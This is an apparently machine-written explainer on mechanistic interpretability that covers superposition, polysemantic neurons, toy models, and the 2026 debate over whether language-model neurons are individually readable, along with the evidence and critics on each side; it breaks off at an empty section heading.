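# Can the overlapping features of language models be separated into modules and read at several levels of abstraction?

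## Neurons, features and superposition

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers design the training procedure, but training sets the model's billions of numbers, and no one writes down what any of them is for. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out what these numbers do by studying a network's internal values and the computations that produce them.

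The neuron is the natural starting point, as the smallest working part of the network. Some neurons have one clear meaning, but many, especially in language models, seem to have several unrelated ones. The leading explanation is that a model stores its concepts as overlapping patterns across many neurons. If so, reading a model requires first separating those patterns. The separated patterns might then group into modules, larger parts that a person can study one at a time. A description in terms of modules, or of coarser things such as beliefs and plans, may or may not be true of the underlying network.

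### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector at each position passes up through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. The stream does no computing of its own. At any depth it is simply the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and every later layer takes its input from it. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

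h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part consists of several heads working side by side, and their job is to move information between positions. A head takes a weighted mix of what the streams at other tokens contain and adds the result to the stream at the current token. The MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately. Its formula is

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

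and the neurons sit in the middle of it. Each row of the matrix W₁ produces one weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. The function σ then bends that sum. In the simplest case σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The single number that comes out is the activation of one neuron, and the neuron's effect is to add its own column of W₂ to the stream, scaled by that number. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, list the variants in current use, among them gated MLPs and "mixture of experts" designs that divide the MLP into many smaller ones.

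The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that halfway through a fifty-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have added their output to the stream as it has dimensions, so the neurons can't each have a dimension of their own.

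Neurons also differ in kind from entries of the residual stream. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, the neuron axes are special, and it makes sense to ask what a given neuron responds to. The stream has no such axes. Rotating every vector in it, and rotating the surrounding weight matrices to match, would completely change the numbers in its entries but leave the model's behavior exactly the same. So an individual entry of the stream need not mean anything.

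### Features as directions

Even where individual neurons have no clear meaning, directions in the space of activations may have one. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. In the linear picture, each feature has its own direction, and the distance along that direction gives the feature's strength. A direction combines neurons in fixed proportions, and a single neuron is the special case in which only that neuron contributes.

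The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as though one constant step led from male to female. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects many later cases, including a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened that direction, the model's text shifted towards the bridge. The survey also shows how fragile such findings can be. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

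They also describe an experiment on OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello. The experimenters trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a property named in advance, to recover the board from the model's activations. Probes for black stones against white ones were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% in the fourth layer. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose stones they were rather than the colors the experimenters had tried first.

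Some features cannot be represented by a single direction. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, days of the week and months of the year lie on circles, which need at least two dimensions. The literature therefore distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak one, that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but finds abundant evidence that single directions approximate some features well over a useful range. The weak hypothesis is enough for most of what follows, though it does not guarantee that any particular feature is a direction.

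The word "feature" has no settled definition, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the field's most significant open questions. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the concept and that changing that activation change what the model does. Many published "features" have met only the first requirement.

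### Neurons with several meanings

A network would be easier to interpret if each feature had its own neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for such neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found many, including families in which each neuron detects curves at a particular angle. They also discussed a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cats' legs.

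To check whether the neuron responds to something cats and cars share, such as roundness or shininess, researchers used a computer to generate images that excite it as strongly as possible. The images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each recognisable and none of them a blend. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to multiple unrelated inputs.

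Polysemantic neurons cause the most difficulty when researchers try to trace a computation. The weight between two neurons with one meaning each has a simple interpretation, such as "wheels count in favour of a car". If both neurons have five meanings, the same weight stands for 25 possible connections, which researchers cannot consider one at a time.

Language models seem worse than vision models in this respect. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a research note, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. A poor score may mean that the neuron has several meanings, but it could equally mean that GPT-4 missed its only meaning.

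Olah and colleagues also found a hint in InceptionV1 about where such neurons come from. One layer has a clean car detector, which responds to windows at the top of its view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer instead spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, a later layer can still tell them apart, and the network needs one fewer neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition.

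### Superposition

The idea has a simple mathematical form. Let h be the activation vector at some point in the network, with m numbers in it. Suppose there are d features, with strengths f₁ to f_d (zero when the feature is absent) and directions w₁ to w_d, each of length one. The additive model holds that

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d = Σ fᵢwᵢ

To read feature i, take the dot product of h with its direction:

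wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} fⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)

If the directions are all at right angles, every product wᵢ·wⱼ is zero and the reading is exact. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, and the sum on the right, called interference, is no longer zero. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by accepting this overlap. This is attractive because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

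*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder, meaning a procedure that estimates the feature values from h, must recover every value to within a stated error. The second condition is included because overlap is not useful if the values are lost.

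In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether training could produce such an arrangement by itself, using networks small enough to check. They generated artificial features, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimised the squared error, with some features weighted more heavily than others. Because the researchers had made the features themselves, they could see exactly where the network had represented each one.

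With twenty features and five dimensions, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. The ReLU version did the same when the features were active all the time. As the features became sparser, it began to represent more than five, at first in pairs with exactly opposite directions and later in other arrangements. When five equally important sparse features were represented in two dimensions, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

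Sparse features can share dimensions with little interference because inputs with two or more active features are much rarer than inputs with one. When only one feature is active, interference can do harm only by producing faint false readings for absent features. The ReLU removes the negative readings without loss, and a slightly negative offset removes the small positive ones but weakens the true signal a little. The remaining errors come from inputs where several features are active at once. If two independent features are each active on one input in a hundred, both are active on only one in ten thousand, whereas dropping one of them causes an error on one in a hundred.

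Real features are hardly independent, so the toy model is too simple in this respect. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text, where some words tend to occur together. The networks arranged related words in clusters and cycles, much like structures that researchers have seen in real language models, and interference between features that occur together could help to reconstruct them. Interference is therefore only sometimes noise that the network must filter out. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their toy geometry would carry over to real networks, and researchers still dispute whether trained language models depend on superposition at all.

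### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition fits on a line. Take two non-negative features and a single dimension, and give the features the directions +1 and −1, so that

h = f₁ − f₂

We can read f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If only f₁ is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the readings are 0.8 and 0, both correct. If only f₂ is active, at 0.3, then h is −0.3 and the readings are 0 and 0.3, also correct. If both are active at those strengths, h is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the readings are 0.5 and 0, so f₁ looks weaker than it is and f₂ appears absent. If both are active at equal strength, h is zero, as it would be on an empty input, so no decoder can recover the features from h.

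How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Shi and colleagues work through the example for features that are independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). The table shows the case p = 0.05. Its last column gives the best estimate from a linear reader, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant. For f₁, that estimate is 0.05 + h/2.

| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU reading of f₁ and f₂ | Best linear reading of f₁ |
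|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 |
| f₁ only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.55 |
| f₂ only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 and 1 | −0.45 |
| both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU reader is wrong only in the bottom row, so its mean squared error on f₁ is p², or 0.0025. The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), or 0.0475, so the reader explains about 95% of the variance. The explained share is 1 − p/(1 − p), which approaches 100% as the features get rarer.

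The linear reader does far worse. Half of the variation in h comes from f₁ and half from f₂, and any linear reader that responds to f₁ must respond just as strongly, with the opposite sign, to f₂. The best linear reader responds at half strength, which explains exactly half of the variance of each feature. Making the features rarer does not help, because the signal and the interference from the other feature shrink together.

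Sharing the dimension and using the ReLU reader gives a total squared error of 2p², here 0.005. That is a tenth of the error from storing f₁ perfectly and always reporting f₂ as absent, which is p, or 0.05. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks with two features and one dimension switch abruptly between dropping a feature and storing the pair in opposite directions as sparsity and importance vary.

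In this example, a linear probe for f₁ would give mediocre results, and an investigator might conclude that the network barely represents the feature, even though a single ReLU can recover it almost perfectly. The number of dimensions a layer needs also depends on how its features are read out, which is why *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear access as separate assumptions.

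### Three ideas that often run together

People often use "distributed representation", "polysemantic neuron" and "superposition" as if they meant the same thing. They can come apart completely.

A representation is distributed when it takes several neurons together to represent one thing. In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) explains the term with an older example about coloured shapes. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. A network could use sixteen neurons, one for each combination, and the code would not be distributed. It could instead use eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and represent a red square by activating "red" and "square". This code, which Olah calls composition, is distributed, yet every neuron has a single meaning and no directions overlap. Or the network could use only four neurons and assign each of the sixteen coloured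 shapes its own on-off pattern. This last code is the most extreme form of superposition. With it, a linear probe can no longer pick out most of the colours or shapes, and the network cannot represent two objects at the same time.

Polysemanticity is a fact about how one neuron responds. It depends on where the neuron axes happen to lie, whereas superposition depends only on the angles between feature directions. A rotation shows the difference. Start with two neurons and two features, one feature on each axis, and turn the directions by 45 degrees:

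w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71)

The second neuron now responds equally to both features, and the first rises with one and falls with the other. If the features were cats and cars, both neurons would look polysemantic. But w₁·w₂ is still zero, so this code keeps the information that the one-dimensional code lost. When both features are fully active, h is (0, 1.42), and its products with w₁ and w₂ are both 1, up to rounding. Rotating the axes back gives two neurons that each respond to one feature. There is no superposition here, because the code has as many dimensions as features.

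A trained network can mix several features in one neuron even without superposition. The activation function gives it some reason to align features with neurons, but other influences work against this. Shi and colleagues review toy models that had ample room for every feature, yet the random starting weights put several features on one neuron and training left them there. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* adds a case in which the mixing is useful. A small network can multiply two numbers x and y using neurons that respond to x + y and to x − y, and someone who varied x and y one at a time would find that each neuron responds to both. The same note's guess is that superposition still causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. The residual stream has no neurons, so it can contain a lot of superposition without any neuron being polysemantic.

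### Five questions

The question of whether a model's features can be separated into modules and read at several levels of abstraction is therefore several questions, and people often mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

1. Do trained language models store their features in superposition, or do their neurons only look mixed?
2. Can a method separate the features into stable units, so that a second run, or a second method, finds the same ones?
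3. Do those units form modules, groups with strong connections inside and weak ones outside?
4. Can a coarse description, in terms of modules or beliefs or plans, be true of the fine-grained network, in the sense that it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the network?
5. Does the result tell a human overseer enough to act on?

Features would be easier to separate without superposition. If a layer holds no more features than it has dimensions, and their directions are at right angles, then some rotation of the activations puts each feature on its own axis, and the task is to find that rotation. If there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can separate them all, because a rotation gives only as many directions as the space has dimensions. Methods that look for more directions than that must also make an extra assumption, usually that few features are active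 at once. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis behind such methods is fundamentally valid or merely useful in practice.

Researchers can work on the later questions before answering the earlier ones. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between taking a network apart to find out what each piece does, and starting with a concept and looking for whatever in the network corresponds to it. The OthelloGPT probes are an example of the second approach. They recovered the state of the whole board even though nobody had listed the model's individual features.

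## Whether single neurons mix unrelated concepts

For several years, most interpretability researchers believed that the neurons of language models routinely mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes this belief and recalls two results from 2023 that supported it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a small one-layer language model and had a rater score its neurons from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the other study, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4 and succeeded for about 1.7% of them by the most generous measure.

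A score of 0, like GPT-4's failures, may reflect the rater's limits more than the neuron's. A one-layer model also has few neurons, so it may mix concepts that a larger model keeps separate.

Nick Cammarata helped produce much of this evidence. He started the GPT-2 project and co-wrote *Zoom In*, the paper that introduced the cat-and-car neuron. Now at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence and that most neurons are understandable on their own.

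### The cat-and-car neuron again

Olah and colleagues had concluded from computer-generated images that neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 has several unrelated meanings. Cammarata now concludes that it detects a V shape. Gao (高, 2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, explains how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. A program that searches for the image that most excites a neuron takes shortcuts, and InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the images whether or not the neuron needed them. The team kept the search close to the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked at what suppresses the neuron most. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat all excited it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

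The flames and the fireboat are the strongest part of this evidence, because nobody who thought neuron 4e:55 detected cats and cars would have predicted them. The same description would also have to cover the furry legs that Olah and colleagues recorded.

The second example in *Zoom In* is a clean car detector whose signal the next layer spreads over a set of dog neurons. This was the original example of superposition. For it to work as superposition, some later neuron has to recover "car" from the combination, and Cammarata now reports that none does. According to Gao, his team used AI agents to trace the signal and cut individual connections, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect left-right symmetric objects seen head-on, such as the fronts of cars and the faces of dogs. Cammarata adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other in print.

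### Retraining the vision models

The last layer of InceptionV1 looked chaotic, with almost no neurons that were easy to interpret, and correcting two examples does not explain why. Cammarata attributes this to an architecture that made deep layers learn badly and weak tools that made them look even worse. To test this, he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

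He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have had more mixed neurons. Their neurons were readable too, but covered broader concepts. A small network had one neuron for cars where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Gao describes a more extreme test, in which the team cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. That layer has no residual stream around it, so information could not bypass the ten neurons. One of them replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered round shapes in general.

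This counts against the idea that scarcity alone produces arbitrary mixtures. But it is a mild test of superposition, because curves and round shapes occur in nearly every photograph. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features shared dimensions only if they were rarely active, and networks with constantly active features dropped the less important ones. A squeezed layer of a language model would be a stronger test, because a feature there may be needed once in a million words, and the hypothesis predicts the most mixing when features are rare.

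Some evidence from vision models is also contrary. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. In one layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variation, while the same share took 2,782 neurons. This result was almost guaranteed, because principal components are defined to capture as much variation as possible. Stronger evidence is that removing components reduced accuracy more than removing neurons in most layers. But AlexNet predates the architectural improvements that Cammarata credits, so the two findings could both be right about their own networks.

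### Recursive generalization

Many neurons respond to an odd assortment of inputs. Cammarata attributes this to what he calls recursive generalization, rather than to neurons packing concepts arbitrarily. During training, a neuron acquires new uses that resemble its existing ones, then further uses that resemble the new ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might well think its first and last uses were unrelated.

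The two explanations differ in how well one use of a neuron predicts its other uses. Under superposition, a network could have grouped its features in many almost equally good ways, so knowing that a neuron detects cats would not help predict what else it detects. Under recursive generalization, its other uses should be a few steps of association away from cats. Cammarata reports that when he retrained the original InceptionV1 and tracked the least readable neurons he could find, they were starting to respond to concepts close to the ones they already detected.

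People can connect almost anything in a few steps, which weakens this account. In Gao's illustration, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers extends to yellow things, then to round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Such a chain explains a neuron only if it is shorter, or easier to find, than a chain between two inputs picked at random. Watching the neuron during training gives better evidence than a story composed afterwards, because it shows whether the intermediate uses came before the later ones.

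### Gated neurons and their two poles

Cammarata's main estimate for language models is a share of neuron "poles", and the reason lies in how current MLPs work. The simple neuron described earlier takes one weighted sum of the residual stream and applies the ReLU, so its activation is never negative. Qwen and Llama models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which every neuron takes two weighted sums and multiplies them:

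activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the vector in the residual stream, g holds the neuron's gate weights, and u holds a second set, called the "up" weights. SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the stream. Some made-up values show the four cases:

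| Gate sum (g·h) | After SiLU | Up sum (u·h) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −2 | 0.28 |

When the gate is open, as in the top two rows, the sign of the up sum determines whether the neuron adds w or subtracts it. These two signs are the poles, and different inputs can produce each one. When the gate is closed, the neuron outputs very little.

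In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and his team does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

The 90% figure counts poles, not neurons, which affects how it compares with the older scores. If one pole of a neuron responded to cats and the other to tax law, the audit would record two poles with one job each, whereas a rater in 2023 would have recorded one neuron with two unrelated jobs. So 90% of poles having one main job does not mean that 90% of neurons do. The toy networks learned the same arrangement for two sparse features in one dimension, with one feature positive and the other negative. The distinction matters less for neurons whose poles are natural opposites, such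 as V shapes and round shapes.

Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it, and on what the auditor counts as a single concept. When he examined smaller sets more closely and looked only at strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He considers any single score a rough guide, and says he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

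### What Goodfire measured

Cammarata's colleagues followed the essay in November with a technical paper on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). In this mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses a few of each layer's small MLPs, called experts, for each token.

They first tested how many neurons matter at a time by setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. The selection changes from token to token, so a neuron that is negligible on one may be among the strongest on another. The result also doesn't show that the surviving neurons have clear meanings.

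Tigges and colleagues studied each neuron's meaning by looking at which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped these patterns of connection into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

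Research agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways. In the detection test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text. A description as broad as "American places" would be almost enough to distinguish passages that activate a Colorado neuron from random ones. Testing with passages about Utah would show whether the description identified the exact concept.

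The simulation test is harder. The researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had guessed token by token from the description alone. The reported score is

damage undone by the guessed activations ÷ the most damage that could be undone

and it came to 73%. The denominator is a ceiling on what can be restored, so this is not 73% of all the damage. The test also covers only strong activations. Within that range it is good evidence, because the guesses have to be right about when the neuron fires and how strongly, and because the score measures an effect on the model.

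In the third test, agents used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

### How many neurons per token

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests whether it holds for others by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Seventeen of the models are dense, meaning they use the whole MLP on every token.

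In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still went up:

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
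| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure is also low partly because of which neurons were counted. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai found that when the shared expert is included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

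They also suspect that the router makes neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only certain kinds of token, its neurons can fire only on those kinds, even if they would also respond to others. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens as when the router did. They have not run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

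None of this contradicts the claim that individual neurons have clear functions, but that alone is far from enough to make a model readable. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 of them for every token.

### Circuits made of neurons

Explaining one behavior does not require every neuron that helps with general prediction. The relevant units and their connections are called a circuit. Researchers have usually built circuits from the entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to re-express activations in a larger set of supposedly cleaner units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether plain neurons would work as well.

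Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next word should be "does", while after "The athletes that the managers like" it should be "do". Let m be the strength of the model's preference for the right form over the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they let its neurons run normally and held every other neuron at its average value. They then calculated

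faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the intact model and ∅ is the model with all the neurons in question held at their averages. A circuit with faithfulness 1 reproduces the model's preference by itself. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but holds the circuit at its averages and lets everything else run. Here the ideal is 0, because any preference that remains comes from neurons that the circuit missed.

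About 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect scores on both measures, and the circuits were as small as those built from SAE entries. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output, which goes into the residual stream and has no special axes, instead of the neurons' activations. Using the activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and RelP, a better method of estimating each neuron's contribution, removed the remaining difference in size. The usual method steps gradually from one sentence to its counterpart and averages the neuron's influence along the way. RelP treats the network as linear around one particular input, which takes a single backward pass and gives less noisy estimates. The resulting circuits were evaluated on the original, unmodified model.

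Neurons in a small circuit may each have more than one meaning. Every sentence in this test involves agreement between a noun and a verb, so the test could not show whether a neuron also handled Korean text. A second experiment addresses meaning more directly, using questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and changed the model's answer by altering them.

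### What neurons add

The older scores all concerned what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied the vector w that a neuron adds to the residual stream, using a tool called the J-lens to translate these vectors into words. They did this work in a fellowship program at Anthropic.

The best example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron is polysemantic by the older standard because these topics are unrelated. An automated description of the neuron, based on what activates it, did not mention John.

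In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This counts against mixing, at least for concepts that the J-lens can put into words, even though superposition itself relies on unrelated features seldom being active together. A neuron can only add multiples of the same vector. If it supplied "cat" on some inputs and "car" on others through one pole, that vector would have to contain both, and both would appear whenever the neuron fired, unless something later in the network removed one of them.

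They also moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that their meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. In Olah's terms, this looks like composition, where several units with clear meanings jointly represent something. In the sequel, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, and test neurons as detectors of harmful text.

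### One concept or two

Whether the John neuron has one meaning depends on why one asks. "John" completely describes what the neuron does to predict the next word, but it is a poor description for finding out whether a model's computation involves hacking, since the neuron is just as active during Bible study. Cammarata raises the similar case of equivalent idioms in two languages, and thinks that whether they count as one thing matters little for interpretability. He cares more about why two things share a neuron. Tigges and colleagues likewise classify neurons by their computations and treat similarity between the texts that activate them as secondary.

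This is a reasonable choice, but it changes the question. The raters in 2023 judged whether a person could see what the inputs had in common by looking at them. Some of the improvement since then comes from better tools and models, and some from accepting answers that the older studies did not look for. No published comparison applies one standard to both the old and new models, so it is unclear how much each source of improvement contributed.

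The role of weak activations is also unsettled. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a *Titanic* neuron that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He says weak activations mostly add related things like these. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. This is a good reason to study those activations first, but a weaker reason to ignore the rest, because a small average rise in loss can include a large rise on a few inputs, and many weak contributions can add up. Tigges and colleagues themselves work on restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which are small and occur when both sums are negative (the last row of the table of gated neurons).

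Descriptions of neurons also change with the dataset, a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that Shone and Dunlap list among the older objections. Goodfire's third test partly answers this objection, because a description that lets an agent write new text with record-breaking activations has captured something beyond the original corpus. The test still cannot rule out a second, unrelated trigger that the corpus did not contain. Such a trigger would hardly matter for ordinary prediction, but it would matter to someone looking for hidden behavior.

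Cammarata's critics have mostly objected that he concludes too much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects several responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the overall outlook. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief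 executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% conflict less than they seem to, because Hilton's figure is about how a model produces its behavior, while Cammarata's is about whether the model's parts have describable functions. Cammarata accepts that it is still unknown how much combinations of neurons matter.

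### Neurons and the residual stream

Neurons exist only in the MLPs, while attention heads determine which information moves from one token to another. When Arora and colleagues estimate a neuron's contribution with RelP, they hold fixed how much each head attends to each token. Their circuits can therefore show what neurons do with the information they receive, but not why the heads moved it there.

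*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that Elhage and colleagues named agreement with observed polysemanticity as the best validation of their toy models. If many of those observations were mistaken, the toy models have lost that support. If every neuron in a layer represented only one feature, that would also rule out superposition among those neurons, because storing more features than neurons would force some neurons to represent several. But this reasoning does not apply to the residual stream, which has no neurons, so the case for superposition there is largely unaffected.

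Neurons that each represent a single concept make superposition in the residual stream more likely. Neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions, so if most neurons have distinct meanings, the directions for those meanings must overlap. Shone and Dunlap's finding that outputs keep their meaning across layers strengthens the argument, since it implies that the layers share one set of directions. The argument would fail only if many neurons duplicated one another.

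Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues from theory for the same division in well-trained networks that are close to full capacity. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than superposition saved. The residual stream needs compression much more than the MLPs do. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a network's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

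In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic in August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) say that each neuron contributes to multiple features, in ways that depend on context. Their main concern is a problem that would remain even if each unit represented only one concept. Suppose that one neuron adds the vector w to the residual stream, and a later neuron reads the stream by taking a weighted sum of its entries with weights r. Leaving out rescaling, the first neuron's direct effect on the second is proportional to the dot product r·w. In a crowded stream, this number will often differ from zero because the directions overlap, even if the two neurons are never active on the same text.

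Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. Anthropic researchers had already seen that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens, and suspected that these were interference weights. Someone who reads a circuit directly from the weights could mistake such a connection for part of the computation, even if both of the neurons it joins are labeled correctly.

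## Separating features with sparse dictionaries

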